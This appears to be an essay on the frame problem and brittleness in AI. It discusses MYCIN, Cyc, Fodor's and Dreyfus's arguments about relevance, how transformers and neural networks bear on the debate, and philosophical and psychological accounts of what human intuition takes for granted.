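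MYCIN dealt differently with Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. McCarthy reports that when a user entered the name of the new bacterium, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful but fairly safe, because the doctor knew that the program could not handle the case. MYCIN gave no such warning when its rules left out a relevant condition.

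In the cholera case, McCarthy was describing what MYCIN would do if given a case from outside its subject, so it would be unfair to count it as a medical error. MYCIN never went into routine use. Some specialists told McCarthy that it would be all right to sell the program to doctors if someone kept its database up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect its own limitations.

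When a questioner asked about this after the lecture, McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. On this view, the program and a competent doctor together were much less brittle than the program alone. But the arrangement also relied on the background assumption that the user would recognise bad advice. McCarthy had stated more generally in an abstract, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), that until programs have some common sense, a human will have to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

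MYCIN gave the doctor limited help with this. It could explain its reasoning only in terms of its rules and goals. A doctor who asked why it was asking for some piece of information would learn which rule used it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a chapter in a book by the MYCIN team, notes that the program lacked the justifications for the rules, and a doctor would need these to recognize when a rule no longer applies.

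### Cyc

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's account of brittleness and proposed a cure. They argued that when people's specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge, which is less powerful but applies more widely. Some of it is in encyclopaedias, and some is what encyclopaedia writers assume their readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also draw analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it. An expert system has nothing to fall back on, so Lenat and his colleagues proposed building a large store of general knowledge for programs to use.

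Writing down so much knowledge takes years, and a program that could acquire it by reading would save much of that work. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains that the team did not start with reading because a program needs some knowledge to understand a text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat thought that word statistics could not settle such questions, and that a program first needed to know something about police and demonstrators. The team therefore planned to write a million axioms by hand, and expected that Cyc could then begin to learn by reading in the mid-1990s.

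Work began in 1984 at MCC, a research company in Texas, and the plan was to spend about ten years on it. Halfway through, Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, a midterm report, argued that the project might conclude after another five. By 1995, according to Lenat, it had taken a person-century of effort. Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms, and had inferred millions more. The axioms included:

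- People eat only when they are awake.
- Another person's nose is normally visible, but their heart is not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Lenat knew that these statements have exceptions. For example, a heart surgeon can see the patient's heart. Cyc therefore treated its assertions as true by default and placed each of them in one or more contexts with their own assumptions. One context assumes that the people involved are more or less healthy, sane, sighted and not babies, and that there is enough light. Another assumes total darkness, and in that context you cannot see anything. To use an assertion from one context in another, Cyc had to bring along any assumptions that the two did not share. Unlike MYCIN, Cyc represented some of its background assumptions explicitly.

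The Cyc team first gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but found this unmanageable. They knew one could very likely see a person's nose and not their heart, but had no basis for writing 0.99982. They replaced most of the numbers with statements that one assertion was less likely than another, and had Cyc compare arguments for and against a conclusion.

By 1995 several working prototypes used Cyc. One looked for database entries that violated common sense, such as an employee apparently hired before birth or listed as their own emergency contact. Another found information across databases for users who didn't know how it was stored. These are sensible uses of common sense, but they do not show that Cyc had overcome brittleness, which would have required it to cope with a wide range of problems that its builders had not foreseen.

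### Why Cyc fell short

Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc was reaching "closure" and that he had very high hopes for machine learning in the next ten years. But according to Stanford Magazine, Cyc had only about 1.5 million assertions after 18 years, around 2002. That seems too few for a system that had begun to read for itself on a large scale. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, calls the results "rather unimpressive" given the resources, and notes that other scholars have harshly criticised the project.

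Perhaps Cyc had too little knowledge. Gryz says that the original plan was for around 100 million handwritten assertions, with up to 30 people entering them at any one time, and that Cyc had just over one million after six years, or about one per cent of the total. But Lenat gives the target as a million, which the team reached, and he called the exact number a "red herring". For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one general assertion that different professions rarely overlap saved the team from writing another million like "surgeons are rarely masons". This is a good reason not to judge Cyc by its number of assertions, but it also makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because nobody can say how much knowledge would have been enough.

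Gryz stresses instead that a database of facts is useless without a mechanism for applying them. His example concerns default logic, not Cyc. Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, a kind of German. Pennsylvania Dutch speakers are usually born in Pennsylvania, and German speakers are usually not born in the United States. Anyone can see that the first rule is the one to use, but default logic supports both conclusions equally. A larger database would contain more such conflicts. The Cyc team tried to deal with them by using contexts and weighing arguments, but gave up completeness of inference for speed and a more expressive language. Cyc could therefore contain everything needed for a conclusion and fail to draw it, much as Dennett's first robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon but failed to infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb.

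The qualification problem suggests a more pessimistic explanation. Contexts save work because a thousand assertions can share one list of assumptions, but somebody still has to write the list. Lenat's example lists health, sanity, sight and light, then ends with "and so on". If nobody adds the assumption that the people are not wearing surgical masks, Cyc will infer that their noses are visible even when they are wearing them. If this explanation is right, a bigger Cyc would still fail in the same way, though less often.

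Lenat answered demands for completeness by saying he had never tried to provide it. Philosophers had failed for millennia to find general theories of time, space and causation, so the team wrote small theories that together covered the common cases. This is reasonable engineering, because a program that handles common cases is useful, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of brittleness, which concerns uncommon cases. His best reply is the original 1985 argument that a system with enough general knowledge can fall back on it when a specific rule fails, but the prototypes did not seriously test this.

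Lenat also said that he and Mary Shepherd had started the project "knowing we had little chance of success", because they could see no alternative. Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text without a million handwritten axioms, an alternative that needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1984. Their success counts against Lenat's view that the knowledge had to be written by hand first, but not against his view that a program needs such knowledge to understand what it reads.

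## How can a thinker find what is relevant without checking everything it knows?

Nobody has fully explained how people find what is relevant. Someone choosing breakfast could draw on anything they know, yet usually decides in seconds. Cyc had a million handwritten axioms but still had to find the few that mattered to each question. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether any computer could identify what is relevant as people do. Neural networks have changed the argument because they often respond to what is relevant without searching through a list of facts. They learn beforehand what usually matters, so it is less clear how they could find something that has never mattered before.

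### Fodor's argument

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) gives an example in which deforestation in Borneo is relevant to breakfast, because the margarine might contain unsustainable palm oil. A list of facts about breakfast would probably leave out deforestation.

Jerry Fodor built an argument on this feature of thought in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and later books. He thought that perception was carried out by modules, special-purpose systems that each have their own small database. A module is informationally encapsulated, meaning that it cannot use everything the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal after you measure them, even though you now believe they are equal. The processes that form beliefs are unencapsulated, meaning that nothing limits in advance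 what information they can use.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People form beliefs in much the same way that scientists confirm hypotheses.
2. Evidence for a hypothesis can come from any subject. Fodor called this property isotropy, and his example was that "our botany constrains our astronomy".
3. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on everything else one believes, for instance on whether the hypothesis makes the whole set of beliefs simpler.
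4. Computation works on local properties of representations, such as the shape and order of the symbols in a sentence.
5. So computation of this kind cannot explain how people form beliefs.

To see the conflict between 3 and 4, suppose that your neighbour's car is missing. "She has gone to work" is a good explanation on an ordinary Tuesday but a poor one on a public holiday. A program can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" by inspecting that one sentence, but it cannot judge the explanation about the neighbour in the same way, because that depends on how well the explanation fits with everything else the program believes. Comparing it with all those beliefs would take too long if the program knew as much as a person, and comparing it with only some of them requires a way to choose which.

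A thinker also needs to know when it has considered enough. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and described the frame problem as Hamlet's problem from an engineer's point of view. A robot that has worked out ten consequences of its plan can't tell whether the eleventh matters until it has worked that one out too.

The comparison with science seems the weakest part of the argument. Scientists may take decades to confirm a hypothesis, and thousands may share the work. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, argue that no physical system could meet Fodor's standard, which would rule out the brain as well as any computer. Their reason is that people can rarely tell in advance what information is relevant to a hypothesis. If they could, researchers would already have known which facts were relevant to curing AIDS.

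This is a good reason to doubt that people take account of all the relevant evidence, but Fodor's defenders don't need that claim. People miss a great deal, yet they still think of relevant facts from distant subjects often enough that it needs explaining, as when someone buying margarine thinks of Borneo.

### Dreyfus and the eyes in the face

Hubert Dreyfus found a similar difficulty in perception. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a program that has to pick out two dots in a picture as eyes. The program must already have recognised that it is looking at a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated features such as its shape and hair from the shadows and highlights. Those features are relevant only in some broader context, such as a domestic scene where one expects faces. To recognise the scene as domestic, the program must have treated the people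 in it as significant and ignored the clouds. If it needs a rule to recognise each context, and every rule applies only in some wider context, it cannot apply any rule without first applying another.

The same regress threatens a program that uses rules of thumb to search its memory. It has many such rules, so it needs another rule for choosing the one that suits the situation, and so on. Wheeler adds, drawing on Terence Horgan and John Tienson, that a system can't judge an item's relevance before retrieving it, but if it retrieves items to judge them, it is back to going through everything. Dennett's robot R2D1 was stuck in this way.

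Dreyfus was writing about programs that build up an interpretation by applying rules to meaningless elements. His regress is a serious problem for those programs. It is less clearly a problem for a system that can recognise the eyes and the face together, since it wouldn't have to recognise either first.

### Stopping early

The best defence of McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates only what an action obviously affects, is that people do no better. A novice chess player can overlook a disastrous consequence of a move even though all the information is on the board. A robot that makes tea doesn't need to prove it has thought of everything. It can ignore the possibility of a spoon in the cup, and look for the spoon later if it needs one.

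The defence works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. Fodor objects that the strategy doesn't explain how to tell what can safely be left unchecked. A program's designer can decide this for a few kinds of action in a small world. But for a robot with a human range of activities, the problem is to explain how it could decide which effects are worth checking.

Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality offers a more general version of the defence. People have limited time and memory, so they use shortcuts to find an option that is good enough. In 1986, John Holland and colleagues proposed a system in which the rules that are strongest and best suited to the goal tend to fire first, so it searches only a small part of what it knows.

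Wheeler argues that shortcuts face a dilemma. If the system has to judge when a shortcut is appropriate, it already needs a sense of relevance. If it applies the shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to think that what it leaves out will be irrelevant. Ignoring every second memory, for example, would make a search faster but no better at finding what is relevant.

The second half of this dilemma is less convincing than the first. Evolution or learning could have shaped a shortcut that usually excludes the right things in the environment where it developed. The system would then not need to judge whether the shortcut was appropriate. It would rely on the environment staying much the same, which is the kind of background assumption that makes a system brittle when it fails.

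Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory explains more precisely when to stop searching. On their view, information is more relevant the more it improves a person's picture of the world and the less effort it takes to process. It can improve that picture by supporting a new conclusion, or by strengthening or overturning an old belief. People try the easiest interpretations first and stop when they find one that is relevant enough. Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here". The host thinks of the open window, which makes sense of the remark, and so has no reason to search through everything else they know about heating.

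The theory works best for conversation, because speakers choose words to suit what the listener will easily think of, whereas the contents of a cupboard aren't arranged to help a robot in this way. The theory also assumes that useful information is often easy to reach, and Fodor could ask why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his general reply to appeals to human limitations was that they don't explain how the mind limits what it considers.

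### Asking the right part of the mind

A thinker may find what is relevant mostly through the way its memory is organised. Shea discusses Peter Carruthers's proposal that a person thinking about a statement should search memory using the concepts in it. Someone asking "Should I have cereal, toast or fruit for breakfast?" would then recall what they know about cereal, toast and fruit, and nothing about bicycles. This lookup is quick, and Shea agrees that it must be part of the answer.

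He objects that it retrieves both too much and too little. Most of what people know about toast has no bearing on today's breakfast, so they would still have to sort through it. The fact about Borneo is not stored under "toast", so the search would have to go from toast to margarine to palm oil to reach it. But a search that follows every such link soon takes in most of what a person knows.

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested in 2005 that the search for relevant information doesn't need a central controller. They based this on Baars's global workspace theory, which describes the mind as many specialist processes working in parallel. These processes compete to put information into a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. This is like reading a question aloud to a room full of experts instead of sending a clerk to look through their files. Each expert only has to decide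 whether they have something to contribute, and they can all do so at once.

This is an attractive answer to the problem of time. It also deals with some irrelevant information automatically. Shea points out that a module trained on language won't settle on any particular output if it receives data from a picture, so it will drop out of the competition.

The difficult cases are those where several specialists have something to offer, or where the one who could help doesn't realise it. The workspace solves the relevance problem only if the most relevant contribution wins, and not just the strongest signal. Fodor's favourite example was analogy, which transfers information between subjects that people had assumed were irrelevant to each other. A botanist in the room will keep quiet during a question about astronomy unless she already sees the connection. So the workspace seems to explain how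 people use connections they have learned better than it explains how they find new ones.

### Why faster search is not enough

Fodor wanted to know how a thinker could work out what is relevant to a task, and fast search does not explain this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine that receives the words "banana" and "mandolin" and, in a fraction of a second, finds every page containing both among several billion. A process can therefore have access to an enormous amount of information and still be fast. But somebody typed in those words, so the example doesn't show how a thinker could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant.

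A fast enough computer might do without the typed words and compare the current situation with everything in its memory. Shea describes a 2023 project by Park and colleagues in which simulated characters, controlled by a language model, live in a small artificial world. The program records every event that each character experiences. At each step, it selects a few memories by how recent, important and relevant they are, and adds these to the language model's input. It measures relevance by calculating how similar each stored event is to the current situation.

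This program does check everything, which is practical because each check takes so little time. Speed therefore helps more than Dennett's fable suggests, where R2D1 needed time to consider each implication. But similarity is only a rough guide to relevance. A news report about logging in Borneo is not much like a breakfast table. If a program misses the report because its measure of relevance is wrong, a faster computer will not correct the mistake.

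### Is there one problem here at all?

Patrick Hayes, who helped to name the frame problem, complained about how the term was used in this debate. Gryz quotes his remark that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". It is also unclear whether Fodor's problem is a single problem. Richard Samuels treats problems of relevance as a family.

It seems useful to separate four problems: retrieving an item quickly, recognising that it matters, knowing when to stop, and weighing a hypothesis against everything one believes. Search engines are a good answer to the first, and relevance theory is an attempt to answer the third. A critic who rejects each proposal because it doesn't solve the whole problem may be asking for a single mechanism when people use several.

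However, separating the problems doesn't solve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sheldon Chow and Fodor on the point that a limited search still needs some way to set the limit. It also cites Samuels for the claim that the problem can arise in neural networks as well as in programs that store sentences. If he is right, using a neural network instead does not by itself avoid the problem.

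### Thinking without representations

Dreyfus thought the mistake was to treat intelligence as the manipulation of representations at all. He drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that people hear a motorcycle or a woodpecker, rather than a pure noise whose meaning they then work out. Similarly, a carpenter using a hammer does not usually think of it as an object with a certain shape and weight. On this view, people are always in a situation where things already matter to them, so they never have to add relevance to meaningless data. Dreyfus also argued that this familiarity with situations is a skill, and that no collection of stored facts could amount to a skill.

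The roboticist Rodney Brooks arrived at a compatible approach from engineering. His robots repeatedly sensed their surroundings and reacted to what they found, instead of keeping a detailed internal model of the world. They had no database to update, so the logical frame problem didn't come up.

Wheeler is sympathetic but finds Dreyfus's proposal incomplete, because it does not explain how a physical mechanism could have this kind of familiarity. He thinks that cognitive scientists have no good reason to abandon representations until they have a working alternative. To find one, he divides the problem in two:

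- The intra-context problem is how a mechanism can act appropriately and flexibly within a given context.
- The inter-context problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say in advance how many there will be.

For the intra-context problem, he describes Barbara Webb's robotic model of a female cricket finding a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to a sound, and she moves towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, link the eardrums to her movements. The activity in these cells fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so only a sound with that rhythm produces the right movement. The cricket therefore never has to classify all the sounds around her and decide which one is relevant.

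Wheeler argues that the context is built into the mechanism that guides a female cricket to a male's song. The cricket is a convincing example of responding to what is relevant without searching for it. But the mechanism works because almost nothing except a male cricket makes that sound where crickets live. A loudspeaker playing the song would attract her just as well. She avoids the frame problem by relying on the assumption that the song comes from a male, which she cannot represent or question.

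Wheeler accepts that many mechanisms like this would not solve the inter-context problem, because each works only in its own context. He suggests that the solution may be a system in which large numbers of parts continually change one another's roles. His examples are GasNets, artificial neural networks in which a simulated gas spreads and alters the behaviour of the neurons it reaches. Researchers have used an evolutionary process to design GasNets that control robots, but only for simple tasks such as homing in on a target. Wheeler describes the evidence as "far from decisive", and these tasks are much simpler than adjusting to a new context, as a person does when they leave a kitchen and walk into a courtroom.

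Dreyfus complained that Brooks's robots respond only to "fixed isolable features of the environment", and he thought that Wheeler had brought the frame problem back by allowing some representations. Wheeler replied that this depends on the kind of representation. He describes a robot that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles and stores only the directions to avoid during its next movement. Those representations are already about what to do, so the robot does not have to work out whether they are relevant.

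Dreyfus preferred the work of neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who found that when an animal learns to respond to a new smell, its brain's patterns of response to other smells change too. Past experience would then shape how the animal perceives everything, without a store of facts to search. This might well describe how familiar things come to seem significant. But when Dreyfus turned to Fodor's hardest cases, he said our background familiarity lets us "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he doesn't explain how we figure this out.

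### What attention does in a neural network

Language models are a working example for this debate that neither Fodor nor Dreyfus had. They use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. Its central component is called attention, which sounds like what a robot needs to pick out relevant information.

A transformer represents each word, or part of a word, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. As *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) explains, attention replaces each vector with a weighted sum of the vectors around it. To find the weights, the network calculates a "query" vector q for the word it is updating, and a "key" vector k and a "value" vector v for each word it can draw on. The weight that word i gives to word j is:

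weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum in the denominator covers all the available words, so the weights add up to 1. The better a word's key matches the query, the more of that word's value goes into the result.

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The robot took the cup from the cupboard to the table, so the spoon in the cup is now on the". If the scaled match is 3 for "table" and 1 for "cupboard", and we ignore the other words, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the model draws mostly on "table". A real model does this many times in parallel and over many layers, with different weights each time.

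*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) stresses that the network learns how attention should operate during training, as it adjusts its parameters to make fewer errors, and that the designer does not specify this. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) interprets the result as a way to identify which words make a difference to each other, even when they are far apart in the text.

Transformers seem to offer a good answer to Dreyfus's regress, at least for text. Grindrod argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that the way they work gives us a new theory of how context and meaning are related. A transformer adjusts its representations of many words together, layer by layer, so each can help determine the others. It therefore doesn't need a rule to identify the context before it can interpret a word. Two dots and an oval could be interpreted as eyes and a face in the same way.

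Attention is not such a good answer to Fodor. In its standard form, it compares each word with every other word available to it, so it doesn't avoid checking everything. This is feasible because the text is limited, and usually a person or another program has already chosen what to put in it. The model's knowledge of cups and palm oil is mostly in the weights that the network learned in training, not in the text, and attention does not search the weights as if they were a list of facts.

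### Avoiding the frame problem

In 2000, Fodor blamed the frame problem for the failure to build a machine that could "translate everyday English into everyday Italian" or summarise a text. Neural networks now do both. Shea's book is the fullest recent attempt to work out what this means for Fodor's argument. Shea concludes that neural networks largely avoid the frame problem rather than solve it. Each relevant experience in training slightly alters a network's weights, so the weights already embody assumptions about what is relevant to what. When a new input arrives, the network therefore doesn't have to select which memories to retrieve.

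Shea also rejects Fodor's assumption that computation has to proceed by small local steps. He compares a trained network to a comet. The comet's path depends on the sun, the planets and countless asteroids, but the comet responds only to the gravitational field where it is. That field already combines all their pulls, so they don't have to be calculated one by one. Similarly, a single step in a network can reflect a huge number of past experiences.

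The comparison shows that sensitivity to many things at once is not mysterious. But every object with mass contributes to the gravitational field, including objects that nobody has discovered, whereas only what affected the network during training contributes to its weights. The network's response may therefore not be isotropic in the way the comet's path is.

Shea himself identifies a limit, which he calls the if-then problem. In an example he takes from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, an animal notices one evening that a tree has come into fruit. The next morning it should turn left to reach the tree. If the animal has only learned responses to inputs, its input is everything it has perceived since the evening before, and it needs a suitable response to every such sequence of perceptions. There are far too many possible sequences to prepare for.

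This may be a little unfair to transformers, because attention can give a model access to the observation about the tree wherever it appears in the text. One learned pattern can therefore cover many sequences. Models can also accept much longer texts than before. But a system that acts for months or years will still build up more history than it can process at every step. The obvious remedy is to store memories separately and retrieve them when needed, as Park and colleagues did for their simulated characters. The system then has to select which memories to use, which raises the frame problem again.

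Shea suggests that people partly solve this problem by searching their memories using learned similarity spaces, in which similar things are close together. How close two things are depends on the dimension considered. A tiger and a dolphin are close in size but far apart in dangerousness, and someone choosing which animal to swim with can consider only the danger. On this account, a concept such as "dolphin" gives conscious reasoning access to many specialised systems, including those for perception and emotion, each with its own learned assumptions about relevance. The Brains Blog's *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's work, points out that language models lack the experiential systems that human concepts connect to. Models that also process images and sound have perhaps begun to fill this gap.

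Machery (2026), in a review also called *Concepts at the Interface*, thinks Shea might be on the right track but doubts that he has explained how people find what is relevant, since similarity is not the same as relevance. Shea can reply that the context picks out the right dimension of similarity, but Machery answers that it has to pick out a relevant one, which looks like the frame problem again. He also sees a tension in the idea that a concept is linked to particular bodies of information, because a thinker with few links can't draw on everything it knows, while many links do little to narrow the search.

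Machery's objection is strongest for new connections. Shea says that people learn these spaces slowly from experience, and that the frame problem is not about how they acquire them. That seems fair for someone choosing a swimming companion, who has had many chances to learn that danger matters. Learning from experience also explains how a shopper who has read about palm oil might think of Borneo at breakfast. But for the first person to connect margarine with the forests of Borneo, a space shaped by earlier experience might have placed the two very far apart.

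## How much does human intuition take for granted?

Human intuition takes for granted more than anyone can put into words. Philosophers disagree about what this background consists of, and so about what should happen when part of it fails. Psychological experiments suggest that even experts' intuition depends on familiar conditions, and that experts often don't notice when those conditions have changed.

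### The midnight snack

Making the turkey sandwich in Dennett's midnight snack example hardly seems to need any thought, but even carrying it to his chair relies on friction and inertia to keep the turkey between the slices and the sandwich on the plate. It also relies on the turkey moving with the plate, as the bomb did with the wagon.

Dennett means that people must have this information in some form, even if they don't think about it. Some of it may be innate, such as the knowledge that an object isn't in two places at once. People have to learn other facts, such as that fridges keep food fresh.

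Introspection misses nearly all of what human intuition takes for granted. Someone planning a snack may notice that they picture an action and "see" its result, but they can't observe how they do this. Dennett compares them to the audience at a magic show, who won't discover how the magician saws the lady in half by watching more closely. Building a robot shows more about what the task requires, because its computer starts with no knowledge of the world and somebody has to supply even the most banal facts.

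People can't store everything they take for granted as a list of separate sentences, because the brain has limited room and the list would take too long to search before acting. They also couldn't store a few axioms and deduce the rest, because most of the facts don't follow from one another. Dennett concludes that people must have some efficient system that can generate many of the facts when they are needed. That seems right, since nobody has memorised that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, yet anyone can say so at once. But he has no account of how the system works.

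### The poisoned turkey

Dennett judges whether an agent is intelligent by asking whether it would have acted differently in different circumstances. If someone had told him while he was making a sandwich that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive, he would have changed his plan. A mindless automaton might have gone through the same motions. In an ordinary kitchen both would make the same sandwich, so we can't tell from success in normal conditions which kind of agent we are watching.

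His example of a mindless agent is the Sphex wasp. In the usual story, she leaves her prey at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, over and over. Fred Keijzer (2013) found in *The Sphex Story* that the original observations were less consistent, and that some wasps gave up the routine after a few repetitions. The wasp is therefore a doubtful example, though the test doesn't depend on her.

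People don't always pass the test either. Dennett mentions "force of habit" errors, in which a routine is surprisingly insensitive to an important change, as when someone who has just moved house drives to their old address after work. People can also rehearse moving a piano and still meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspects that people seldom paint themselves into corners mainly because they have heard about fools who did, and because they check their progress as they go. Passing the test seems to be a matter of degree, depending on which changes the agent would respond to.

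### Searle's Background

The philosopher John Searle agreed that the background is enormous but denied that it consists of knowledge. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he points out that "cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but that someone who ran over the cake with a lawnmower would not have done what you asked. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver it to the customer's home, set it in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets.

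The customer might try to prevent misunderstandings by making the order more precise. Searle argues that this can't work, because there is no limit to what they would have to add and each addition could also be misinterpreted. A customer who adds "Put it on a plate", for example, still hasn't said that the plate should be within reach. He concludes that people can understand sentences only because they have what he calls the Background, a set of capacities and know-how that don't represent anything. Dreyfus held a similar view of skill. Someone who leans on a desk is committed to its being solid, but they may never have formed a belief about it.

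Searle argues that nobody could apply the word "cut" without some assumptions, such as that objects are solid and tools can penetrate them. He is replying to a possible objection that words have fixed meanings and people merely expect cutting to happen in the usual way. If that were so, someone told to cut a mountain would fully understand the order and should just ask how to do it.

Searle's second reason supplies the missing argument for the premise about incomplete lists. McCarthy's rowboat example suggests that a list of conditions will keep growing. If Searle is right, even an infinite list would not be enough, because an agent needs an ability to apply the list that isn't another item on it. This is a good argument against a background made of sentences, but Dennett also rejects the list, so it doesn't show whether he or Searle is right.

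Dennett and Searle disagree partly about whether being able to handle solid objects counts as having information about them. Searle's terminology makes this harder to settle. *Social Rules and the Social Background* notes that he insists the Background has no representational content, yet uses phrases such as "background presupposition", which suggest that it does. *Exposing the background* defends a non-representational account of the Background's biological part, on which bodily capacities can be directed at things in the world without having content. Dennett could describe the same capacities as information in a form other than sentences, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between the two descriptions.

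### Wittgenstein's certainties

Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (new edition, 2025) consists of notes he wrote between late 1949 and his death in April 1951, prompted by conversations about the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore had held up his hands as proof of an external world and claimed to know many such obvious truths. Wittgenstein thought "know" was the wrong word because, in his view, knowledge requires grounds, and the certainty that you have hands doesn't rest on any (Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, 2024).

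You need grounds to doubt something, and you have to remain certain of other things. If you seriously doubted whether this was your hand, you would also have to doubt whether you knew what "hand" meant, and then you couldn't state the doubt. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges on which a door turns.

Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard differ on whether these certainties are propositions, which can be true or false. Moyal-Sharrock thinks they are ways of acting. For example, people leaving the house show their certainty that the front door is there by walking towards it without hesitation. The philosopher Annalisa Coliva thinks a hinge is both a judgement and a rule for making other judgements. Moyal-Sharrock's reading makes Wittgenstein's position similar to Searle's, while Coliva's allows that a thinker may represent hinges.

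### When the background fails

If Dennett is right that people rely on expectations, they should be startled when one proves false. They can then fall back on a deeper understanding of the situation. But if their routine doesn't account for the relevant fact, they will carry on as usual.

Searle expects a breakdown to turn something a person took for granted into something they can think about. A visiting philosopher attended seminars on the Background at Berkeley and was unconvinced until there was a small earthquake. He then realised that he had taken it for granted that the ground doesn't move, without ever believing or even supposing it. Wheeler describes a similar idea in Heidegger, that people switch from using equipment smoothly to practical problem-solving when it breaks or goes missing. A driver with a puncture sees the tyre as the thing that has interrupted her journey, not as a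 lump of rubber with a certain mass.

On Wittgenstein's account, giving up the most basic certainties would leave a person unable to judge anything, because they would have nothing to test a claim against. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard quote his example of a friend who one day imagines that he has long been living somewhere he has not. Wittgenstein would call this a "mental disturbance" rather than a mistake.

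Wittgenstein compared the certainties people take for granted to a river-bed, which can shift. Lanzetta notes in *The Erosion of Certainty* that Wittgenstein found it inconceivable that anyone had been to the moon. Astronauts landed there in 1969, the year *On Certainty* first appeared, and people changed their minds without any general collapse of judgement. Some certainties seem much easier to give up than others, and Wittgenstein's prediction that judgement would collapse without them seems to apply only to the most basic ones.

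The earthquake doesn't refute Dennett, who could say that the visitor was surprised because the visitor unconsciously expected the ground to stay still. Surprise is evidence that a person was relying on something, but it doesn't show what form that reliance took. The argument connecting the frame problem to brittleness only requires that people can rely on a condition without thinking of it, and all three accounts agree that they can.

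### What infants expect of objects

Psychologists have used surprise to study the expectations of infants, who can't yet describe them. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen, which either stopped when it reached the hidden box or swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen it many times. This suggests that they expected the box to go on existing and to block the screen.

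Later researchers questioned this interpretation. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues tested infants of about the same age who had not first grown used to the screen. These infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was possible, perhaps because they liked watching more movement, though Baillargeon's control groups had shown no such preference when there was no box in the way. Other researchers found that the effect could depend on how familiar the infants were with the display. The drawbridge experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that five-month-olds know about hidden objects, but studies with other displays also suggest that infants have expectations about objects in their first year.

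### Chess masters and random positions

Experts acquire additional background knowledge in their field. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, and asked them to reconstruct the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, all three remembered only a few, and the master had no advantage.

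The usual explanation is that chess masters have learned thousands of common patterns, so they can remember several pieces as one unit. A random position breaks the unstated assumption that the pieces reached their squares through sensible play.

However, Chase and Simon tested only one player at each level. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that masters keep a small advantage with random positions. They remember about twice as many pieces as weak players, though still only five or six. A plausible reason is that a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. The masters' skill shrinks greatly outside its usual conditions but doesn't disappear.

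### When a familiar method hides a better one

The chess experiments show that experience can stop helping. It can also do harm, as Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, you have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and need to measure 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. Luchins gave people several puzzles that needed this method, and then one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old method still works, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is easier.

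Roughly four in five of those who had practised the long method used it again on puzzles that a shorter method would also solve, while almost nobody without the practice did. The next puzzle had jars holding 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, and only the short method (28 − 3) works on it. Nearly two-thirds of the practised group failed to solve it, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

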